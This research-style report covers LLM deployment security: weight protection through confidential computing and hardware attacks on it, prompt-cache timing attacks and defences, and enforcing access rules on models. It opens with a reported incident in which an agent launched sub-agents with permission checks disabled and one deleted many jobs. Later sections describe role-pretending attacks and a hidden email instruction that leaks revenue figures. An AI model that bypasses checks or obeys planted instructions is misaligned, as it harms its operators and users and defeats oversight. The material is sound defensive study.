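An AI agent can also have an insider's access. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes this agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm it because the company's monitoring didn't cover the agents. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

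In both cases Anthropic controlled the systems and could change them. It has much less control over the staff of a cloud company that owns the machines.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but the serving engine has to decrypt them before it can use them. On an ordinary rented machine, the operator's administrators may be able to read them from memory at that point. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. On a GPU such as NVIDIA's H100, it works roughly like this:

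1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the key in a service that the cloud operator doesn't control.
2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the software that manages the server can't read it.
3. The GPU starts in a confidential mode that blocks outside access to its memory. It agrees on a temporary key with the virtual machine, and they encrypt the data that passes between them.
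4. The CPU and the GPU each produce an attestation report. This contains measurements, or digital fingerprints, of the firmware and software in use, together with a random number from the developer. Each chip signs its report with a key built into or derived from its hardware.
5. The developer's service checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates and the measurements against an approved list. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
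6. If everything matches, the service sends the key in a form that only that virtual machine can open.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPU.

The developer's service applies this test:

*Release the key if and only if the signatures are valid, every measurement is on the approved list, and the reports are fresh.*

Attestation proves which software is running but doesn't prove that the software is safe. If the approved serving engine has a flaw that lets an attacker read its memory, the service will still release the key to that engine. Anyone who can add a measurement to the approved list can get the weights by approving a program that copies them, so changes to the list should also require two people.

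Confidential computing seems to slow a small deployment only modestly. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the H100's confidential mode slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and that the slowdown nearly vanished for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data moving between the CPU and the GPU, which takes a smaller share of the time when the GPU has more work to do. They measured a single GPU, so the result is a weak guide to a model spread over many, where the links between GPUs need protection too.

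### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, De Meulemeester and colleagues showed in *Battering RAM* that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat parts of this protection with a device that costs about $50. The device sits between the CPU and a DDR4 memory module, an older type, and redirects memory requests after the machine has started. This let them get around protections from both Intel and AMD.

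*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) extended such attacks to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The targeted CPUs always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted traffic and looked for repeats to recover secret keys, including one that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. That key let them forge a report and make AI work appear to have NVIDIA's GPU protection when it had none.

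This matters most at step 5. If an attacker can forge a valid report, the developer's service may send the key to an unprotected machine. The attacker might not need to enter the data centre, because a signing key taken from a server bought for the purpose could also work. A developer can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from specific chips that it knows are in a particular building, although the cloud operator still has access to those chips.

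The attack requires both administrator rights and physical access. An outside thief will rarely have both, but a cloud operator acting as a company can have both whenever it wants. Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as outside the scope of their protections. The H100 is harder to tap this way because its memory is in the same sealed package as the processor, though the GPU doesn't encrypt that memory. Confidential computing is therefore a good defence against a curious or bribed administrator who works remotely, but it is doubtful whether it protects against a cloud operator that owns the building.

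### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

In November 2025 this became a dispute about Anthropic's policy. The version then in force promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams" but excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

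1. The promise covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. All three companies run Claude in their data centres, apparently ordinary ones, so the weights are there.
3. A senior executive could order a team to alter the access logs or send a new copy to a different machine. The team would then have almost unlimited physical access.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

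Habryka complained that Anthropic's practice didn't match its written commitment. He didn't call the arrangement especially reckless, and he estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would think such a theft worth attempting in the next year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to cloud deployments without exception. Habryka asked whether this meant the three companies couldn't extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton pointed to the May 2025 change that excluded sophisticated insiders.

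Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, at first said that the same change put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. He thought "insider" naturally covered people at other organisations with authorised access, and cited a US government definition. He also doubted that cloud executives would approve such a theft. Habryka answered that almost everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the wider reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while readers had expected it to exclude 50 to 100.

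Karnofsky then shifted his position, explaining that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people authorised to access the weights themselves. In his view, the promise covered the threat from cloud staff who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation, and he believed Anthropic was well protected against them. He added that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners. On this reading, the dispute moves from the meaning of a term to whether the machines can be secured against the companies that own them.

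Others in the discussion defended the cloud companies. Amazon says that its Nitro servers give employees no way to access customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gap in that claim. The defenders also objected that Habryka hadn't shown why the existing controls would fail. He replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference calls for measures that most data centres lack.

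The 2025 hardware attacks support Habryka's fourth step, at least for machines that rely on the CPU protections those attacks defeated. His third step is weaker. Altering logs and moving machines would probably involve several people, any of whom could report it, and the company would be committing a serious crime against its own customer. The risk is probably small today, but it would grow if stolen weights became valuable enough to justify the crime.

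Anthropic's stated reason for the May 2025 change also fits the narrower reading of "insider" better. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic argues that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" doesn't significantly affect the risk. If the exclusion also covers people at three cloud companies, this reasoning doesn't account for all of them. RAND's level 3 includes insiders as senior as a member of the research team, so ASL-3 offers less protection from insiders than RAND's level 3 does, despite the matching number.

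Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version doesn't define "insider". The weight-security appendix to Anthropic's February risk report repeats the old definition of sophisticated insiders and still excludes them, but doesn't say whether they include cloud staff. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, the August report keeps the exclusion and says that no leading developer can yet stop such insiders or the most capable states. It also warns that the risk grows as Anthropic adds computing power from providers whose security is uneven. Anthropic could state whether its definition covers people who work for its cloud providers without revealing any of its defences.

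## Whether a shared prompt cache can be made safe between tenants

Much of what customers send to a language model is identical. An AI company may put the same 2,000 tokens of instructions in front of every question, and a prompt cache lets the serving engine avoid processing them each time. But a tenant whose answer starts unusually soon can infer that someone else recently sent the same text. An attacker needs only an ordinary account to exploit this leak, unlike the leaks through GPU hardware. Operators can give each tenant a separate cache and lose the benefit of sharing, or keep one cache and build each tenant's identity into it. Researchers disagree about how much of the benefit the second option can keep.

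### How a prompt cache works

Before a model writes its first token, the engine processes the whole prompt. For each token, it computes numbers called keys and values, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin with the same tokens therefore produce the same keys and values for those tokens, so the engine can store and reuse them.

To find a stored beginning quickly, the serving engine vLLM cuts each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens. It gives every block a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash:

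*h₀ = H(block 0)*

*hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)*

A block's hash matches only if everything before it matches too. A prompt of 2,119 tokens has 132 full blocks. If a second prompt first differs from it at token 1,990, the engine can reuse 124 of them, but if the prompts differ at token 5, it can reuse none.

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed responses with and without a cache hit on an NVIDIA A100 GPU running a seven-billion-parameter model. With a shared beginning of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the engine had to compute everything and 32.8 milliseconds when it found the beginning in the cache. With 1,447 shared tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. Addagada took these times from the server's counters, so they leave out the network delays a remote attacker would face. On some services, including OpenAI's and Groq's, an attacker doesn't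 need to time responses, because each response includes the number of tokens that came from the cache.

### The attacks of 2024 and 2025

An attacker who knows how a prompt begins can recover more of it by trying continuations and keeping the one that is already in the cache. EarlyBird, published in 2024, did this one token at a time, using a language model to propose likely tokens and measuring the wait for the first token of each answer to detect cache hits.

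*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PromptPeek, an attack that relies on the order in which answers come back. The SGLang engine can prioritize the requests with the longest cached beginnings. The attacker surrounds each guess with dummy requests, and a correct guess is answered before them.

InputSnatch, also from 2024, assumed that the attacker already knew a form's fixed wording and wanted only what the victim had filled in. In a test on medical data, its attack recovered 62% of diseases but only 13.5% of the longer symptom descriptions.

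*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collects the attacks' published success rates. EarlyBird succeeded 89% of the time, with about 113 requests per token. PromptPeek succeeded 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the attacker's goal, with 148 to 306 requests per token. PromptPeek would therefore need 7,400 to 15,300 requests to recover a 50-token secret, and the victim's text would have to stay in the cache throughout. Addagada gives the attacks' rates as "up to 100%" but rightly warns against comparing them, because the attackers started with different knowledge and had different goals.

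### Free text and filled-in forms

Guessing one token at a time works only if the cache can match single tokens, and vLLM no longer allows blocks that small. With blocks of 16, the attacker learns nothing until all 16 tokens are right. A vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about 10⁸³ combinations, so recovering free text this way is infeasible.

Many business prompts, however, aren't free text. Suppose a bank's application uses fixed wording to ask the model for the transactions on a given account. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, so an attacker sending 100 requests per second would need more than 11 days to try them all. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers keep cached text for a day at most. But an attacker who only wants to know whether the bank recently looked up a particular account can send a single request with that number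 filled in. The attacker already knows every other token in the block, so the size of the block makes no difference. With a list of a thousand customers, the attacker could check each one.

The check is harder to do by timing than Addagada's argument suggests. If little text follows the account number, a correct guess may save the engine only one more block of work. Sun and Xiao found that an attacker could learn almost nothing about a hit of that size from the wait for their own answer, but they also found a better way to detect it.

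### What commercial services changed

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) describes a way to test services from outside. One account, acting as the victim, sends a prompt. A second account sends a prompt with the same beginning, and the auditors check whether the answers start sooner than answers to new prompts. They repeat the test with two accounts in the same organisation and with two in different organisations. A speed-up between accounts in different organisations means that the service shares its cache among all customers.

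*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers have since limited each cache to one account or organisation. Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and detected no sharing between accounts that used them directly, but did find sharing when both accounts went through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers under its own credentials. On Groq, the second account's requests always hit the cache. On Fireworks, the difference in timing was far too large to be chance. On OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests hit the cache, well below Fahey's 50% threshold for detection, but the prompts were random, so accidental matches are unlikely. The sharing disappeared when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys.

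In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested for shared caches using four requests. Alice sends a new random text, Bob sends the same text, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends something unrelated. If only the second and third responses report cached tokens, Alice and Bob share a cache. The test was positive for 12 of 28 model labels on OpenRouter, and those 12 carried about a third of the traffic considered. On one route, the researchers also recovered a planted 16-bit secret, which a random guess would get right once in 65,536 tries.

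The providers' barriers worked as designed in these cases, but they didn't separate the relays' customers from one another. OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, and allows 100 workspaces in each organisation. A relay with more than 100 customers in one Anthropic organisation therefore can't give each customer its own workspace. None of the five open-source relay programs that Sun and colleagues ran tied each customer to a separate provider credential by default. As when an agent uses an engineer's login, the check is sound but applies to the wrong identity.

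### Separate caches and secret salts

A separate cache for each tenant stops one tenant's requests from matching text cached for another. How much this slows responses depends on how much text the tenants' prompts share. In three sets of prompts that Chu and colleagues examined, 9%, 25% and 63% of the text could be reused between users. On real GPUs, separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2% to 9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

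An operator can get the same isolation inside one cache by adding a salt, a value that differs for each tenant, to the first hash:

*salt(p) = HMAC(secret, p)*

*h₀ = H(salt(p), block 0)*

Here *p* is the tenant's identity, and HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the operator's secret key. Every later hash depends on the first, so the salt changes them all. Two tenants who send the same text therefore get different hashes, and neither can hit the other's blocks. Computing the salt takes about a microsecond, and vLLM already accepts one with each request.

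Addagada reports that salting cut the success of all three attacks to zero, but acknowledges that this result follows from the simulation's design. Yan and Zhang (2026) provide better evidence in *Mirage*. They ran attacks against SGLang on NVIDIA A40 GPUs, and salting stopped every one. Salting also lengthened the median wait for the first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model, as did separate caches, because neither method lets tenants reuse each other's cached prompts.

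Salts don't work for semantic caches, which return a stored answer when a new question is similar to an old one. The match depends on meaning, which a salt doesn't change. An operator has to give each tenant a separate index of stored questions instead.

### Salting only the private part

If 40 customers' prompts all start with the same public instructions, a salt on the first block makes the engine process those instructions separately for each customer. Addagada proposes leaving the common blocks unsalted and adding the salt at block *k*, where the prompts diverge:

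*hₖ = H(salt(p), hₖ₋₁, block k)*

Earlier blocks stay shared, and later ones become private because their hashes build on this one. For a prompt with 2,000 common tokens and 119 private ones, Addagada estimates a wait of 41.2 milliseconds, so that

*benefit kept = (149.6 − 41.2) / (149.6 − 32.8) = 92.8%.*

Addagada extrapolated the 41.2 milliseconds from the earlier measurements without running the method, because vLLM can add a salt only at the start. The often-quoted 93% is therefore a forecast for one favourable prompt. With 1,500 common tokens, the same estimate falls to 62.6%. Sun and colleagues tried a similar split on one relay and replayed 5,713 requests through a model of the costs. The split kept most of the reuse and raised costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. This supports Addagada's idea, but it is also a modelled figure.

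Any tenant can still test whether someone is using the common part. This is harmless if that part contains only public instructions, but a coding assistant's prompt may open with a company's own source code. Someone also has to decide where the private part begins, and placing the boundary too late exposes any private text before it.

### Sharing by content or by behaviour

SafeKV, a system by Chu and colleagues, keeps every new cache block private until automated screening clears it for sharing. Simple rules look for patterns such as phone numbers, a small language model checks what the rules can't settle, and a large model handles the cases that remain doubtful. SafeKV makes a shared block private again if other tenants' requests start to look like attempts to guess its contents. In tests of the working system, it handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as separate caches did. Its protection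 depends on the screening, because any tenant can detect text that SafeKV wrongly clears.

*CacheSolidarity* (2026) lets one tenant reuse another's text once, then marks the text so that later attempts get less of it from the cache. It does this without judging the text's content.

Mirage, the system Yan and Zhang published in November 2026, keeps even sensitive text in the shared cache and tries to hide cache hits from anyone who seems to be guessing that text. It counts the different continuations that arrive for each sensitive prompt prefix. The first is served at full speed, but a second one soon afterwards triggers a lockdown, during which the gateway holds the first token of each answer until about when it would have arrived after a cache miss. It delays all later tokens by the same amount, so that the spacing between them doesn't reveal a hit. In one test, an ordinary first visit took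 150 milliseconds and a request during an attack took 418.

Yan and Zhang compared the defences on the same GPUs. These are their results for a model of eight billion parameters, where OptiLeak is a newer attack that reads the order of answers, as PromptPeek does:

| Defence | EarlyBird succeeds | InputSnatch succeeds | OptiLeak succeeds | Wait for first token, near full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
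| None | 33.4% | 34.2% | 81.8% | 542 ms |
| Separate caches | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 1,858 ms |
| SafeKV | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 1,777 ms |
| Mirage | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 611 ms |

The waits were measured in a test that favors Mirage, in which 64 tenants share one sensitive text. On public text, SafeKV was as fast as Mirage. In another test, Yan and Zhang used one count for all tenants, and Mirage misclassified ordinary variety as an attack and delayed 93% of legitimate requests. A separate count for each user removed these delays, but Yan and Zhang tested this only in simulation.

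The argument for allowing a free first request is that one guess can't reveal a secret with many possible values. This is true of free text but much less reassuring for the bank, where one request is enough to check an account number. If each user has a separate count, an attacker with 20 verified accounts might get 20 free checks.

### Whether a busy server is protection enough

Other customers' requests make response times less regular, which might hide the timing signal without any added defence. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (September 2026) tested this on a vLLM server with real users. The paper measures the signal with Cohen's *d*, the gap between the average times for cache hits and misses divided by their typical spread. It fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two programs began sending extra requests, and adding more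 programs made no clear difference.

Another experiment measured how often a cache hit was faster than a miss, with 50% being the result expected from guessing. Without extra load, hits were faster 65% of the time. This fell to 53% when extra requests overlapped the attacker's about 61% of the time, but rose to 57% when they overlapped almost all the time. Tests on SGLang were inconclusive.

Abu Bakar says that a busy server is not a defence. The operator doesn't control the load, and an attacker can wait for a quiet hour. An attacker may also get better results by repeating the test. Abu Bakar calculates that a majority vote over nine tries is right 90% of the time without extra load, and 56% of the time at the worst point for the attacker. Nine tries may be hard to arrange, though, because the attacker's first request puts the text in the cache, so later requests hit the cache whether or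 not the victim sent that text.

Abu Bakar also timed only the attacker's test request. Two months later, Sun and Xiao showed that timing the requests queued behind it reveals much more.

### Where the saved time goes

An engine such as vLLM works in steps, each with room for a fixed number of tokens. When it finds part of a prompt in the cache, it skips that work and starts on the next request sooner. Sun and Xiao's attack takes advantage of this:

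1. The attacker sends a quick burst of small "listener" requests, then the text to be tested, then more listeners. Each listener contains new text and asks for one token.
2. If the tested text is in the cache, the engine skips it, and every listener behind it moves forward in the queue.
3. Listeners that finish in the same step get their answers together, so the attacker can count the steps and see whether the later listeners moved forward.

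On an idle server, a cache hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore detect the hit by timing one of those requests, without timing the answer to the tested text.

Sun and Xiao measured the attack's advantage, which is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the chance of the same answer when it isn't. The advantage is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for guessing. They replayed recorded traffic from a real service on one vLLM server. At up to half the server's capacity, a single test had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Under the same loads, timing the test request itself had an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text. Ordinary traffic therefore hides the signal Abu Bakar measured but not the one Sun and Xiao used. At three quarters of capacity, their test's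 advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, and much of the loss came from the server dropping the victim's text to free memory.

On an idle server, the listeners could detect a single block of 16 tokens, which is enough for the bank's account number. Under load, the attack needs longer texts. It can also check only texts the attacker already has, and even with an accurate test, a positive result is less reliable when few of those texts are cached. Sun and Xiao's lower bound on the chance that a positive result is correct is 62% if one candidate in 100 is cached and 14% if one in 1,000 is. They didn't attack a commercial service, whose settings might make the steps harder to count.

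The attack defeats defences that hide only the cache hit. Sun and Xiao simulated a perfect defence of this kind, and the attacker's advantage was still 0.96 to 0.99. Random delays of about 20 milliseconds, which Addagada had tried in simulation, barely helped. To cut the advantage to 0.1, Sun and Xiao had to add delays averaging 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to every response, depending on the length of the text and the arrangement of the listeners. They also ran CacheSolidarity's code on a GPU and detected the first reuse with an advantage of 0.98. The marks that CacheSolidarity leaves on reused text were almost as revealing.

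Sun and Xiao didn't test their attack on Mirage. Yan and Zhang count it as a strength that the GPU keeps serving other requests at full speed while the gateway holds an answer back, but this lets the listener requests finish sooner when the cache saves time. Mirage would have no reason to delay the listeners, because they contain new text. The attack would therefore probably work, but it needs testing because Yan and Zhang's server ordered its queue differently from the ones Sun and Xiao attacked.

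Sun and Xiao also proved a limit that applies to any design. Suppose *k* other accounts have sent a text, the allowed advantage is *ε*, and a tenant's wait can vary by at most *R* milliseconds. For tenants within ordinary rate limits,

*average time gained from the text ≤ R × k × ε.*

In Addagada's measurements, *R* is about 117 milliseconds. If one other account has sent the text and the operator allows an advantage of 0.1, a tenant can save at most 11.7 milliseconds on average, a tenth of the full saving. If the operator allows no leak, the tenant saves no time. The provider could still benefit, for example by using less energy, but it would have to add pauses to hide how much work the engine had skipped.

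The limit also applies to Addagada's partial salt, but there the operator chooses what leaks. Tenants can share cached instructions that everyone already knows, since it hardly matters if a stranger learns that someone is using them. The rest of each prompt needs a separate salt for each group whose members trust one another. Sun and Xiao recommend that providers accept the salt from whoever knows who belongs to each group, which is often a relay or an application rather than the provider.

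## Whether a model can enforce access rules itself

Salting keeps tenants from reusing each other's cached text, but they still share a model. That model may have been trained on one customer's contracts, or may be able to call a tool that issues refunds. A company whose users have different rights can train the model to withhold what each user shouldn't have, or it can use ordinary software outside the model to decide what the model may see and do for each user.

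A model that enforces access rules itself could be more selective than a filter that allows or blocks whole documents. For example, it could tell a nurse about a patient's medication but leave out billing details that appear in the same sentence. However, users may talk the model into the wrong decision.

### Telling or teaching the model the rule

The simplest method is to state the user's role and permissions in the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. Developers can also fine-tune the model on examples that pair a role and a request with the right response, either an answer or a refusal.

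Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, compared these methods on a task where models turn questions into database queries. They used 153 databases from the Spider benchmark and 80 from BIRD, whose databases are more complex. Each database had four roles, from one that could read everything to one that could read very little. The model had to write a query if the role allowed it and refuse otherwise. In another design, a second model checked the finished query against the policy.

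These results are for Mistral 7B. The F1 score combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that the system refused. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Role and policy in the prompt | 0.599 | 0.552 |
| Second model, GPT-4o-mini, checks the query | 0.874 | 0.816 |
| Fine-tuning on role-labelled examples from Spider | 0.933 | 0.663 |

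Fine-tuning worked best on the kind of database the model had trained on, but lost most of its advantage on BIRD. How much a second model helped depended on which model did the checking. When Mistral checked its own queries, the Spider score was only 0.661. Some smaller models wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the query anyway.

Long policies caused more errors. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote and checked the queries, the BIRD score fell from 0.904 with policies of about 2,700 characters to 0.690 with policies of about 22,700. Klisura and colleagues also report that wrongly permitted queries rose from 5.5% to 33%, which conflicts with their finding that the system refused 97.4% of forbidden requests under the long policies. One of these figures is probably mislabelled, so the results don't show how many of the errors were disclosures and how many were needless refusals.

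An ordinary program produced the correct answers by comparing each query's tables and columns with the policy. A company could use such a program, or the database's own permissions, to make the decision without a model.

Models have a harder task when they must learn the rule from examples alone. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) invented organisations with 20 roles and fine-tuned six models on 6,000 examples for each version of the data. For each request, the examples included a role that was allowed to make it, that role's superior, a role that wasn't allowed, and a role from outside the organisation. The test had 1,000 requests, half of them forbidden.

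| Source of the requests | Forbidden requests answered | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| An existing set of instructions | 24% to 34% | 17% to 23% |
| Invented company requests | 30% to 50% | 5% to 15% |

The test was demanding because half the requests were new and the models had to infer unwritten rules. But even on reworded requests from the training data, the models were right only 76% to 82% of the time. Almheiri and colleagues didn't study how to change roles after training. An administrator can edit a Kubernetes role in a minute, but changing a learned rule may require more training. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) describes teaching a model to reason about authorisation before it answers or calls a tool, but this reasoning is also learned.

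### Changing what happens inside the model

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the main weights stay fixed. In *AdapterSwap* (2024), each category of data has its own adapter, and the system loads only the adapters the user is allowed to access. One test treated each website as a separate category and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Mistral scored 1.9 with access to the right adapter and 28.2 without it. A user without access gets a model that hasn't learned the restricted text, provided the main weights haven't learned it either.

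*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) instead registers a secret token for each adapter and trains a small network to recognise the token and choose the adapter. The network always chooses the same adapter for the same input, but because it learned how to choose, that adapter could be the wrong one every time.

Steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, propose a version that needs no further training:

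1. Before deployment, developers average the activations for sample questions under each department's permissions. Each average, *c*, is that department's anchor.
2. When someone from department *p* asks a question, the system measures how far the activations, *h*, are from that department's anchor.
3. If they are close, the model answers normally. If they are very far away, the system refuses.
4. In between, the system moves the activations towards the user's anchor and away from the anchors of departments *j* that the user can't access:

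*h′ = h + α(cₚ − h) − β Σⱼ(cⱼ − h).*

α and β set the strength of the two movements. Zhang and colleagues tested this method, which they call AAAC, on three models with 11,000 questions covering five departments. The violation rate was 0.5% to 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the rules were in the prompt. The rate is based on restricted terms in the answers, so it can miss information that a model discloses in other words. Users who pretended to have another role still succeeded 8.4% to 10.1% of the time. With these thresholds, about one permitted question in 20 also triggers steering or a refusal.

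*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that permissions mostly affect a few directions in the activations. In one model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns a separate adjustment for each permission level within such a small space. The test used medical-system records, four roles and four permission levels, with about 3,000 questions per level.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B disclosed restricted information | Qwen 2.5 7B disclosed restricted information |
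|---|---|---|
| No rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 2.5% |

With PERMIT, Llama still gave 81% of the permitted information, about the same as with no rules. When prompts told it to act as an administrator, it disclosed restricted information 1.0% of the time. The text given to the models included the restricted information, so software that removed it beforehand would have prevented these leaks. PERMIT is more useful where permitted and restricted details are too mixed to separate. Sun and colleagues present PERMIT as an addition to existing access control and claim no formal guarantee.

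Least-privilege language models limit which computations a request can use. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, split some of a model's weight matrices into ordered pieces, each the product of a column *bᵢ* and a row *aᵢ*. The operator chooses how many pieces, *g*, the model may use:

*W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g.*

One component collects facts about the request, another chooses *g*, and a third applies it. In tests on models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, lowering *g* reduced accuracy on hard tasks first. Rauba and colleagues could weaken a model's performance in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, without much effect on other subjects. They didn't test users with different roles, so they didn't measure how often a model would disclose information to the wrong user. They warn that clever prompts or further fine-tuning may recover suppressed abilities.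 Hiding one tenant's documents could be harder than hiding chemistry, because the documents may not correspond to particular pieces.

### Filtering documents before the model reads them

Companies can keep private documents out of the weights altogether. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document store for passages that bear on the question and adds them to the prompt. The search ranks passages by relevance, however, and a competitor's contract may be highly relevant. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, found that unfiltered search exposed another tenant's data in 98% to 100% of test queries. Their remedy is an attribute-based rule:

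*Give the model passage d if and only if d is relevant to the question and the user may read d.*

Filtering documents by access rights eliminated the leaks between tenants and added very little delay. Filtering works best during the search. If 40 tenants have equally relevant documents and the search returns the ten best passages, filtering afterward leaves each tenant with an average of 10/40, or a quarter of a passage. With filtering during the search, all ten passages come from documents the tenant may read.

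*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, reports a stronger objection to late filtering, which exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries in one study. Arceo and Narsing argue that a late filter still protects tenants if it runs before the system builds the prompt. The study may have counted everything the search fetched, including text that never reached the model. Either way, early filtering is better because less software handles text that the user is not allowed to see.

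### Checking each tool call

A similar check can control what an agent does. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) built a proxy for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and call tools. The proxy shows the agent only the tools its role permits and checks the role again at each call, in case the model names a tool it wasn't shown.

Uppala wrote 200 tasks designed to tempt an agent into using a forbidden tool, and drew the tools from a registry of 507. In one, a user tells an analytics agent, "I'm the CFO", and demands a $5,000 refund. These are the shares of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool:

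| Model | All tools visible, no rule | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the models couldn't choose tools that the proxy had hidden. The other columns probably overstate the danger, because the test forced the models to pick a tool. In a separate test, Uppala gave the models 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy and let them decline. With the rule in the prompt, Haiku called no tool 99% of the time, compared with only 13% for Llama.

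The proxy didn't refuse any permitted calls. On 140 ordinary tasks, it raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, compared with listing the permitted tools in the prompt. The proxy's processing took about 1.5 milliseconds per tool listing in a local test.

### Is an external check really a guarantee?

Uppala argues that a model's compliance is only probable, while access control needs a guarantee. The argument is strongest when an attacker can keep trying, because the chance of at least one success grows with each attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts at PERMIT's 1.0% rate under attack, and a 58% chance in ten attempts at AAAC's 8.4% rate. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. None of these experiments used today's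 strongest models, which would probably make fewer mistakes, but a company would still have to estimate the error rate for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

An external check guarantees only that the system applies the written rule to the information it has. Arceo and Narsing assume that the login system identifies the tenant correctly, that every document has the right owner's label, and that the database applies the filter faithfully. A wrong label defeats the filter, as it does any attribute-based rule. Similarly, Uppala's proxy doesn't protect against a stolen signing key, a malicious tool description or an agent that delegates to another agent with broader permissions. It also grants or denies access by type of tool, so an agent allowed to issue refunds can still refund the wrong customer.

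Data can also leak through channels that an access check doesn't control, such as response times. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which database permissions reduced leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. But in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) reconstructed hidden database records from response times. They could do this because the database searched those records before filtering them out.

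A permission check can also cover too few people. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an email assistant. Bob emails Alice to ask for a meeting date and hides an instruction telling her assistant to use a project's revenue, in millions, as the day. Alice is allowed to read the revenue figure, so a check on her permissions allows the search. The assistant drafts "7th May", Alice sends it without noticing anything wrong, and Bob learns that the revenue is $7 million. Bhatt and colleagues would let the assistant use a document only if everyone in the conversation is allowed to read it or Alice explicitly agrees to share it.

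Fixed rules are still better than learned ones despite these failures, because an auditor can find and correct a wrong label but can't read a model's weights to find the request that will fool it. Whether the deciding rule is fixed or learned matters most, and this doesn't always depend on whether the rule operates outside the model. Liu and colleagues report that ARBITER, an external filter that uses AI to judge roles, scored 0.89, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. A fixed rule can also decide which adapter to load, even though the adapter works inside the model. Companies should use fixed rules wherever they can write them, and add learned ones for distinctions too fine to write down.

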